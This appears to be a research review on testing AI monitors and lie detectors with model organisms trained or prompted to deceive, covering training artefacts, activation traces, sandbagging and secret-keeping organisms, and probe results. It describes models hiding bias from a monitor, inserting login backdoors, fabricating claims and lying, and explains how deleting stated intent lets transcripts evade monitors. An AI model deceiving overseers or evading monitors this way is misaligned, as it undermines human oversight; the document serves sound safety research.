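The text-completion results suggest that document-trained models reproduce their training text. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, measured how often this happens when nobody is trying to provoke it. The team tested AuditBench's document-trained versions of Qwen 14B, a smaller model than the Llama used for the main results, without the system prompt about PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus.

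Some of the prompts were about AI, where such a mention is less strange, so Arcadia had a sample of 300 leaks judged. Of these, 41% were complete non sequiturs, in reply to prompts unrelated to AI, technology or the model itself. About half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, this comes to around 3% of all completions. One prompt asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", and the model trained to flatter people answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of combining analysis with personalised praise.

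A monitor would need very little skill to catch this answer, because the model states its own fault in it. Like the reference to "the user" in METR's prompted sabotage runs, this leak gives the misbehaviour away, but it comes from the training rather than from the prompt.

Arcadia compared model organisms from three collections, including AuditBench, with the models they started from. Nearly all the model organisms scored much lower on preference coherence, which measures how consistent a model's preferences are on a scale from 0 to 1. Many also followed instructions less well and predicted ordinary web text less accurately, though they mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. An AuditBench model trained to defer to users went from using thinking blocks (the marked-off sections where a model writes its reasoning) correctly 100% of the time to 56%. It sometimes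 left out the markers and sometimes filled a block with junk, including the Chinese word for "law enforcement".

The replies under the post weaken several of these findings. A member of the AuditBench team said they had trained the models without reasoning, using a new chat format without thinking markers, which probably explains the broken blocks. He added that the team made little use of the Qwen models and based its main results on Llama. Another commenter thought the preference result might be real but found the rest weak. The drops on MMLU were very small, and significant only in models trained to be poetic, flattering or humorous, which one wouldn't expect to answer test questions normally. The same is largely true of instruction-following, and predicting web text is a poor measure for models trained to be assistants.

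These objections seem right about the damage. In a check that supports them, Sheshadri and colleagues ran three of their Llama models on four tests of instruction-following, and the models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on average. But the objections don't address the leaks, and the second commenter agreed that the trained quirks are more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditors.

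The AuditBench author said that the team had no good way to train models that reason, because it is harder to stop a model from revealing its secret when it thinks in writing. The AuditBench models therefore can't be used to test a monitor that relies on reading the chain of thought, which is where the best-known artefact of prompted examples appears.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a clearer case of damage in their own models. They scanned 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour, and in about a fifth of them the model had finished its answer and then written the user's next message. All but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst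 model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

A classifier trained on the faulty models' transcripts could have learned to detect these messages, which are unrelated to flattery or secret loyalties. The team found the bug because they checked for side effects, which people who build model organisms don't always do.

Some damage may be hard to avoid with the usual method, because the training text comes from a different model. De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 write answers showing a trait, such as concern for animals. GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen model they were about to train then each rewrote the answers to state the reasons more explicitly. Training Qwen on GPT-4.1's version produced a stronger trait than training it on its own, but did more harm to its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, so a researcher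 who wants a vivid behaviour has a reason to choose the more harmful data. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) tentatively attribute the harm to an unfamiliar style of reasoning that the model uses badly. They found that a little training in its old style recovers most of the lost performance.

### Traces in the activations

A careful researcher can find leaks and junk tokens in the text. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, even on inputs unrelated to the trained behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 33 model organisms, including models trained on documents stating false facts, models trained on harmful advice and models trained to keep a word secret.

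The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through each organism and the model it came from. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's at a middle layer and averaged the differences over all the texts. The resulting list of numbers shows how fine-tuning shifted the model in general. They translated this list into the words the model most associated with it. They also added it to the organism's activations while the organism answered ordinary requests, which exaggerates the shift.

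Both revealed the subject of the training. The steered answers of a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and terms related to risk. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while the shift was exaggerated, the model recommended high-growth stocks. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

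Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every training example shares the same subject, so the model learns to keep that subject active all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Half of the conversations used to train AuditBench's transcript-trained models were similarly unrelated to the intended behaviour, which may partly explain why those models were harder to audit.

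A comparison of the same trait in prompted and fine-tuned models suggests that training can install something cruder than a prompt does. In *A balloon effect* (2026), the traits concern animals such as the chub, a freshwater fish. When the fine-tuned model was writing numbers, the word pieces that had risen most in probability were the beginning of the animal's name and its spelling variants. Among the words the prompted model favoured, "fish" was the closest in meaning to "chub", but it ranked only 2,588th in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had strengthened the name with little effect on the concept. If trained misbehaviour works the same way, a probe could detect a narrow signal that a model with a more general disposition to misbehave might lack. However, a fondness for fish is quite different from sabotage, so the result may not carry over.

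Probes have done well on trained misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple probes can catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. It suggests that model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming would not be. This is a conjecture, since nobody has a real schemer to compare them with, but one would expect the opposite if training reliably produced harder test cases.

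A model trained to misbehave can seem well-behaved to somebody who only reads its answers. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One of them, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Kane and colleagues tried to bring out the behaviours without the trigger, using ten kinds of attack and 100 answers per attack from each model. The five models showed their behaviours no more often than control models trained to behave well throughout. The attacks tested only for the behaviour itself, so they don't rule out a trace in the activations.

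Kane and colleagues could still separate the organisms from the controls by fine-tuning each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, while updating only a small random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned to show it openly sooner than a model without it. This also worked on seven AuditBench models, which they had chosen for clearly showing their behaviour before the test.

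The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5% of its parameters updated, its level of fabrication reached 64% of the level after full training, while the level stayed at zero for two behaviours it was not known to have. Learning a hidden behaviour quickly therefore seems to come with having the behaviour, however the model acquired it, and is not an artefact of model organisms. A detector that relies on a trace like this has a better chance of working on natural misbehaviour than one that relies on leaked documents.

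### Behaviour that further training removes

Trained misbehaviour can also disappear easily, which is another sign that it can be shallow. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of model organism that deliberately withhold what they know. They found that further fine-tuning on unrelated material removed the deception from most of them.

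De la Fuente and Conmy observed something similar in two models trained for good behaviour, one on example answers alone and the other on documents followed by example answers. Both then received more training on harmless, unrelated questions. At the worst point, the model trained without documents had lost 88% of the improvement, and the one trained with documents had lost 39%. These results are only suggestive for misbehaviour, because they come from single training runs and the behaviour was desirable. Still, training on documents may make a behaviour last longer while also making it easier to discover.

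This fragility can distort a monitor's test indirectly. Monitoring doesn't change the model, but researchers often train an organism further, for instance to make it a better agent or to stop it confessing. If this training removes the behaviour and nobody checks, the test set will contain transcripts without misbehaviour labelled as positive examples, and the monitor will look worse than it is.

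Finke and colleagues built a model organism that keeps its behaviour for longer. They trained it on responses that a model gave when instructed to withhold answers. The instruction was no longer in the input, but the trained model still reasoned as if it were, treating withholding as a policy it had to follow and not as part of a larger plan to mislead people. They note that a monitor with access to this reasoning could detect the withheld answer there.

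### What the traces do to a monitor's score

Premise 3 is therefore true of the instruction but not of artefacts in general. Trained examples can contain leaked documents, invented user messages, damaged reasoning, shifted activations and behaviour copied from an exaggerated performance. A naturally misaligned model would not need to have any of these. Whether they raise a monitor's score depends on where the tester gets the benign examples.

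Suppose a monitor catches 60% of an organism's misbehaviour by detecting the misbehaviour itself, and has a false positive rate of 5%. The organism also mentions PRISM-4 in 15% of its answers, whether or not it is misbehaving, and the monitor flags every mention. These flags raise the catch rate to 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 66%. If the benign examples come from the original model, which never mentions PRISM-4, the false positive rate stays at 5% and the monitor looks better than it is. If they come from the organism, the false positive rate rises to 5% + 0.15 × 95%, or about 19%, and the monitor looks worse than it is.

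The effect could be much larger for an activation probe, because the shift that Minder and colleagues measured appears even on unrelated text. If the benign examples come from the original model, a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting the organism, much as Kumar's probes detected the deceptive prompt. A probe can't use the general shift this way when the benign examples come from the same organism, because the shift is then present in both the benign and the misbehaving examples.

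That precaution is easy to take, since most organisms behave normally most of the time, but it doesn't remove traces that appear only when the model misbehaves. An organism trained on exaggerated demonstrations will produce blunt positive examples and ordinary benign ones, as a prompted model does.

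## Whether the examples are what their labels say

Some positive examples may be mislabeled, which is a more basic problem than being too easy to catch. A tester can check the label "backdoor" by running the code and looking for one, but checking "lie" requires knowing what the model believed when it wrote the sentence, and checking "deception" also requires knowing what it was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly, because researchers lack examples that they can label with confidence.

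They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give somebody a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They use a practical definition of belief, in which a model believes something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification from research on animals. Passive deception comes from what an animal is. A stick insect, for example, can't stop looking like a stick. In conditioned deception, an animal reacts to its surroundings by instinct or habit, as an opossum does when it plays dead. In tactical deception, one party acts because of the effect this will have on another's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing. Only tactical deception is strategic in their sense.

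It is often hard to tell a habit from a tactic. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet may be tricking its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If the owner acts sceptical and the dog carries on in the same way, it is probably following a habit. A single transcript doesn't show how a language model's behaviour would change in different circumstances, so the equivalent test is to vary the details that would matter to a deceiver, such as what the reader already knows, and compare the results.

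In one of their cases, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its bias deliberately, or training may just have reinforced a harsher tone. Smith and colleagues expect the latter because the training was so narrow, but say that confirming this would take further investigation. Until then, a deception detector that doesn't flag these summaries could be missing deception or working correctly.

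The two kinds of deception may also have little in common inside the model. A detector could then catch every strategic lie and still score poorly on a test set made up mostly of reflexes.

### Models that may only be acting

Companies train their models to be honest assistants, so researchers often get them to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, makes the model a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and went on to assure him they were. MASK counts this as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying to anybody, and the description of its posture suggests that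 Gemini was writing fiction too.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they were likely to see prompts like those in MASK in deployment. The larger and newer models found most parts of MASK unconvincing, and all the models except Gemma rated most parts much less plausible than a control set of real user prompts. Because asking this could itself make a model suspicious, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each prompt. It often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the control prompts.

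Neither result shows how a model interprets a prompt while answering it, because the model may assess realism only when asked. A follow-up message that tells the model it can stop role-playing and asks it about itself gives better evidence. After MASK prompts, this message almost always got Gemini to stop playing the character.

A wrong answer can also come from a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, as if lying to prevent harm, but then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which would defeat the purpose of lying. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse and obey at the same time, although it may have meant to deceive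 and been unable to leave out the explanation.

A dishonest answer can also be labeled honest. In another MASK scenario, a church's assistant knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model said they were, but reassured the visitor with invented details: the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary, and a pest-control firm was dealing with them. MASK checks only what the answer says about the staff's awareness, so it counts the answer as honest. If a detector flagged the answer because of the invented details, that would be counted as a false positive.

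One can settle the role-play question by definition. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when it is speaking in character. They reason that users receive the same false information whatever the model's motive. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them from personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and ran existing probes on them. Most probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But only the false answers followed persona prompts, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt, as Kumar's did. When they put both true and false answers after the persona prompt, several probes did much worse. The AUROC of their version of the "did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from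 0.90 to 0.33.

The definition of a lie determines whether an AUROC of 0.33 is a failure. If a lie is instead a statement that contradicts the persona's beliefs, every label in this second test flips and the same scores give an AUROC of 0.67.

But the probes may not be tracking anyone's beliefs. In a further test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The researchers supplied correct answers in the wrong brackets and incorrect answers in square ones. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate the incorrect answers as more honest. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on examples where obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer, and it reached 0.98 on the persona test with the shared prompt. So once researchers settle on a definition, they can improve a probe that detects the wrong thing.

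### Prompts that may change what a model believes

Some prompts may make a model believe the false statement, so that repeating it is honest. Smith and colleagues conclude that this happened when they gave Gemini system prompts stating that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such prompts would otherwise be a convenient way to produce lies, because the truth is known and nothing in the text shows that the statement is false. Gemini said that it was Gemini only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or in response to prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough. The models they tested also found the Qwen prompts far more plausible than those in MASK.

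The contrast between the two prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. "Stop role-playing" cancels an instruction to pretend, but a model told outright that it is Qwen was never instructed to pretend. A model that merely follows its system prompt closely would therefore behave the same way. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation partly because implausible identities, such as political figures, don't stick as well. This is a reasonable point, but they describe the observation as anecdotal. A model's belief about its identity may also be unusually easy to change, since it has little evidence beyond what its developers trained it to say.

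Beliefs about the world seem harder to change with a prompt. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. The model stayed in character on every question about its identity, but a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones showed little change in how it represented the claims those figures got wrong.

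In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a special tag in the prompt. When an unmodified Qwen3-8B went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They also decoded the model's activations into words while it processed answers that treated the fact as true. Terms such as "false" and "incorrect" came up well above the usual level.

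A prompt can produce a knowing falsehood, role-play or perhaps a sincere mistake, so testers have to check which one they have for each claim and each model.

### Why fine-tuning does not settle the question

Smith and colleagues started their project hoping that model organisms would avoid these problems. But they give several reasons why even a researcher who trained a behaviour into a model often doesn't know what the model is doing and why.

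Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model what to do, but doesn't necessarily change what it believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Its wrong answers are closer to an opossum's reflex of playing dead than to a bluff. It may not know that the answers are wrong, because the training could have taught it that the name changes which answer is right. The same doubt applies to sleeper agents.

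Fine-tuning can have deeper effects. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with two ways of training a persona into Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how far false claims moved on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. They also had the model assert false claims, told it that many experts disagreed, and counted how often it stood by the claims.

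| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the persona models were tested on claims that their historical figures believed, while the shift for emergent misalignment was measured on claims that deny or excuse atrocities. The probe may also partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the lightly trained persona model seems to be acting much as a prompted one does, while the misaligned model may have come to believe, at least in part, what it says. If it has, its denial of an atrocity is harmful but not clearly a lie, and a lie detector may be right not to flag it.

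Implanting a false belief with synthetic documents doesn't spare researchers the work of finding out what a model believes. Some hoped it would, because if they know what a model believes, they can label any statement that contradicts the belief a lie. But they can check that the implant worked only by questioning and observing the model, as they would with a model that had no implanted belief.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether Llama 3.3 70B really believed 24 false facts that had been implanted in it. They told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find the errors in texts that agreed with the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact. Beliefs implanted by training on documents mostly survived, while beliefs from prompts often collapsed. Training on documents worked less well for false facts that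 contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it is hard to say whether the model is lying when it uses the law.

The remaining option was to train models to hide their lies better. This makes the test harder for a detector, but it also removes the tester's evidence, because if a model never admits to a belief, the tester can't tell from its answers that it has one. Sutradhar and Roger had this problem when they fine-tuned a model to accept any fact in the tag, then rewarded it for using the fact without naming the prompt as the source. The model named the prompt less often, but they warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

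Researchers can avoid this problem by using beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, the models with a secret about the user's gender reveal what they deny through their French word endings. Cooney and colleagues could also read the hidden behaviour in their organisms' chains of thought. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but limits which beliefs researchers can study. They add that a belief's stability probably depends mostly on its content, and much less on whether it came from a prompt or from training.

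### Labels for acts and labels for intent

These doubts matter much less for a monitor meant to catch harmful acts. Suppose an agent is writing a website's login system, and its code accepts expired access tokens, so somebody who has left the company can still get in. A tester can check this by trying an expired token. The transcript is then a valid positive example for a monitor that looks for security holes, whether the agent followed a secret instruction, responded to a trained trigger or made a mistake.

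For a detector of intent, the same transcript means something different in each case:

| Possible label | Secret instruction | Trained trigger | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code has a security hole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent knew about the hole | Yes, if the instruction asked for it | Unclear | No |
| The agent meant to harm or deceive the people it works for | Doubtful, since they gave the order | Unclear, since it may be a reflex | No |

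The prompted agent inserted the bug deliberately, which may be enough for testing a monitor of knowing sabotage. But it did so because it was told to, and as far as it could tell, the person who gave the order knew about the bug. If it then reports that the login system is secure, it is stating something it knows to be false, possibly without expecting to fool anyone. A lie detector that counts every knowing falsehood should flag this report, but it is much less clear whether a detector of strategic deception should.

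With act labels, the tester should run the same check on the benign examples, because an honest agent that forgets to verify the expiry date has also produced a positive example. If the tester leaves that example labeled benign, a monitor's correct detection of the hole will count as a false positive.

Wrong intent labels can raise or lower a detector's score. Suppose a test set has 100 statements labelled as lies, but in 30 of them the model was only acting. A detector that catches every real lie and ignores acting has a measured catch rate of 70%. A probe that only recognises deceptive prompts, like the one Kumar trained, could flag all 100 and score higher. The overestimation argument describes the probe, but prompted examples make the first detector's catch rate look lower than it is.

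### Why "intentionally misaligned" is a poor target for an adversary

Intent labels cause the most trouble in adversarial testing, where someone keeps rewriting positive examples until the monitor no longer flags them. The test only works if the rewritten examples are still positive. With the login system, the tester can check this by trying the expired token again after every rewrite, but there is no such check for the label "intentionally misaligned".

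Suppose the agent originally wrote in its reasoning that it would leave out the expiry check so that it could get back in later. The adversary's easiest way to get the transcript past the monitor is to delete that sentence. The transcript then looks like the work of an agent that forgot the check, as honest agents sometimes do. The monitor gives it a low score, and it is hard to say that this is wrong. Removing the evidence of intent makes the example harder to flag and its label less certain, so the adversary ends up with disputed cases instead of clear misses.

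If a transcript is still labelled misaligned because of where it came from, the label describes the agent and not the transcript. Two agents could write the same text, one deliberately and the other by accident, and a monitor that reads only the text has to give both the same score. It is also unclear whose intention the label would refer to, since a helpful model, a prompt and a human editor may all have contributed to a rewritten transcript.

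A tester could keep only the transcripts that a panel of experts unanimously considers intentional. This would make the labels reliable but leave out most of the subtle cases. The agent in MALT that replaced the clock can be confidently labeled as cheating intentionally, largely because it described the trick in a comment. Strict intent labels therefore select for obvious examples, which raises the measured catch rate whether the examples are prompted, fine-tuned or natural.

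### Whether detectors might generalise anyway

An optimist can reply that none of this matters if detectors trained on simple cases also work on strategic deception. Machine-learning methods often generalise this way, and a detector can learn something useful from imperfect examples.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers a partial test, using scenarios that either ordered Llama 3.1 70B to deceive or only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on ordered deception had a balanced accuracy of 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. Transfer from spontaneous to ordered deception was better, at 98%. These results are encouraging, although the 89% comes from the best of several ways of training and applying the probe. When probes had to distinguish fabrications from omissions and honest answers, the one trained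 on ordered deception identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications.

The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous examples. More importantly, the scenarios give the model a reason to deceive, and Smith and colleagues suspect that prompts of this sort produce role-play. The probe may have generalised from role-play the model was told to perform to role-play the scenario hinted at.

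Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether generalisation succeeds, because the test would need reliably labelled examples of strategic deception, which are missing. They don't claim that it will fail. The lack of a test matters even if generalisation would succeed, because a company would need good evidence that a detector works before it paused a deployment because of an alarm, especially if the model had done nothing visibly wrong.

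One proposed kind of test doesn't require labelling individual lies. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards bluffing, and only one has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is providing useful information. But in a game such as Werewolf, where some players have secret roles that require them to lie, a detector could help just by identifying who has which role. Current models may also need a private scratchpad to bluff well, and anyone allowed to read it could probably spot the lies without a detector.

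## The same lie detectors on prompted and trained lying

The second premise of the overestimation argument is that prompted examples raise a monitor's score because they are blunt or carry artefacts. In the most direct test of this so far, Cooney and colleagues ran four lie detectors on models told to lie and on models trained to lie. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false when making it, with or without any intent to deceive. This definition avoids the dispute over reflexes and strategies, but they still had to find out what each model believed.

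### Lies told on instruction

They built their prompted test set, Varied Deception, from a public collection of trivia questions, using a language model to remove those with wrong or ambiguous answers. Each model under test first answered the questions with a neutral prompt, and they kept only the questions it got right, taking a correct response as evidence that it knew the answer. The model then answered each question twice more, once with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying. Some of the lying prompts put the model under pressure, some give it a role to play, and some just order it to lie. Half of the lying prompts also tell it to stick to the lie if challenged. The test set has about 5,000 samples, and they made another 3,000, with different prompts and questions, for tuning the detectors.

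The lies in this set all come with lying prompts and the honest answers with honest ones, so a detector that only recognises deceptive prompts, like the probes Kumar trained, could do very well on it. Cooney and colleagues also concede that a role-playing prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. They use the set mainly to compare detectors with one another.

### Distilling a prompt into a model

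The trained liars are 13 model organisms that reason in writing before they answer, built on two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Four of the seven hidden behaviours, including inventing citations in answers about AI safety, come from AuditBench. Two more are secret beliefs about the user's gender, one that the user is female and one that the user is male. The seventh is underperforming on maths questions in English while doing its best in other languages. Seven behaviours on two models would make 14 organisms, but one was left out because it did not lie consistently enough to train detectors on.

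The researchers made all of them by prompt distillation, which turns something a model does on instruction into something it does without one:

1. They wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, when to show it, and how to respond if somebody asks about it.
2. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions. Some should bring out the behaviour, and others are borderline cases where it should not appear. The researchers added ordinary trivia questions so that the model would behave normally elsewhere.
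3. The base model answered all of the questions with the system prompt in place.
4. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the answers and the reasoning, so that they fitted the intended behaviour better.
5. The researchers deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts.

The model organism thus learns to imitate its own prompted behaviour. This should damage the model less than training it on another model's writing, as in AuditBench, but anything artificial about the prompted behaviour may well carry over into the trained model.

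The prompts give specific instructions about the reasoning. The gender-secret prompt tells the model to think explicitly that it knows the user is female, and then that its policy is to deny this in the answer. It also tells the model never to mention the system prompt, even in its reasoning, and to treat the secret as "knowledge that has been trained into you".

### Checking that the model holds the secret

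Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained their own. The builders of the existing models had often checked only that the behaviour appeared. Many had also used Llama 3.3 70B, whose confessions are poor evidence of what it believes because it also confesses to things it doesn't do. When asked about the four behaviours from AuditBench, an ordinary copy of Llama that had not been trained to have them confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. The two Qwen models did so on 2.5% at most.

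As their main check, they discarded every test conversation in which the organism's chain of thought showed no clear sign of the secret. But they had trained the organisms on this kind of reasoning, so an organism could have learned to write that the user is female as a habit, without the belief affecting anything else it does.

They therefore gave some of the organisms new tasks in which the secret was relevant but nobody asked about it. For example, a translation might require the user's gender, or a hedge-fund interview puzzle might be a maths problem written in words. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. They didn't expect 100%, since a model can often answer such questions acceptably without using its secret. By comparison,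 an earlier organism from another group, trained to believe that the user is female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

This is better evidence than exists for most model organisms, but it has two gaps. First, the new tasks covered only the gender and maths organisms, so the reasoning is the only evidence for the four behaviours from AuditBench. Second, a model that uses a secret while translating may not draw on it when someone asks about it directly. This gap becomes important for the maths organism.

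The researchers asked each organism directly about its hidden behaviour, which it denies having. They also asked control questions of the same form about things that weren't true of it. For example, they asked 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 about traits such as the user's age or hair colour. The lies and the honest denials look much the same, and neither come with a system prompt that could reveal the lie. The prompted and trained test sets therefore differ in more than how the model came to lie.

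### The four detectors

The Apollo probe, named after the organisation Apollo Research, was trained on statements of fact under honest and deceptive system prompts. Cooney and colleagues cut off the last five words of each statement, so the probe learns to tell the two prompts apart before the model has said anything true or false. Its score for an answer excludes the reasoning.

The Did-You-Lie probe, which the paper introduces, scores the model's "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question. It is trained on answers about which country a famous city is in, with prompts that tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. An honest model and a model that doubles down on a lie both answer "no" to the follow-up question, so the probe has to distinguish them by something other than the word itself.

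The unrelated-questions classifier, the one that uses answer probabilities, was trained on at least 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 lies about science questions.

The fourth detector is the chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt. The researchers chose its threshold of 8 out of 10 by judgement and did not tune it.

The researchers trained the first three detectors separately for each model, including each organism. They trained an organism's probe on activations from that organism under instructions to deceive, then tested the probe on the lie the organism had been fine-tuned to tell. This rules out the simplest explanation for a failure, that the detector was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of a public set of ordinary chat answers.

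### An earlier success and its threshold

The Apollo probe performed very well on models that nobody had trained to lie. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still thought this was not good enough for a robust defence.

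Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the individual token scores from all the ordinary answers and used the value that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, the catch rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The old threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

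The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, so it's still true that the probe ranked deceptive answers above honest ones almost perfectly on those test sets. It was unclear whether the probe would do so elsewhere.

### What happened on the organisms

The table gives the median scores of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The last column is a rough estimate of the best balanced accuracy any threshold could have achieved on the trained lies.

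| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Best possible balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The Apollo probe has some signal on trained lies, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold is in the wrong place to use it. Its balanced accuracy is 0.52, which means that its catch rate is only 4 points above its false positive rate. It might, for example, catch 5% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers.

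The researchers set the detector's threshold on ordinary chat and then applied it to denials of hidden behaviour, which explains the balanced accuracy near 0.5. If these denials all score lower than ordinary chat, the detector flags almost none of them, and if they all score higher, it flags nearly all of them, whether they are true or false.

One can estimate how much of the fall comes from the threshold by assuming that the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions of equal width. If their means are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2) and the best possible balanced accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 0.75 gives a d of about 0.95 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.68. For the prompted lies, the same calculation gives best balanced accuracies of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.85, all within about two percentage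 points of the measured values, so the thresholds were about right for those lies.

On this estimate, about half of the Apollo probe's 33-point fall is lost signal, and the rest is a misplaced threshold. Lost signal accounts for about three quarters of the fall for the unrelated-questions classifier and about four fifths for the Did-You-Lie probe. Cooney and colleagues credit the Did-You-Lie probe with retaining the most signal. That is true of balanced accuracy, but only because its threshold is better placed than the Apollo probe's; the two probes rank trained lies equally well. A tester could correct much of the threshold error by calibrating on denials known to be honest, but this would not recover the lost signal.

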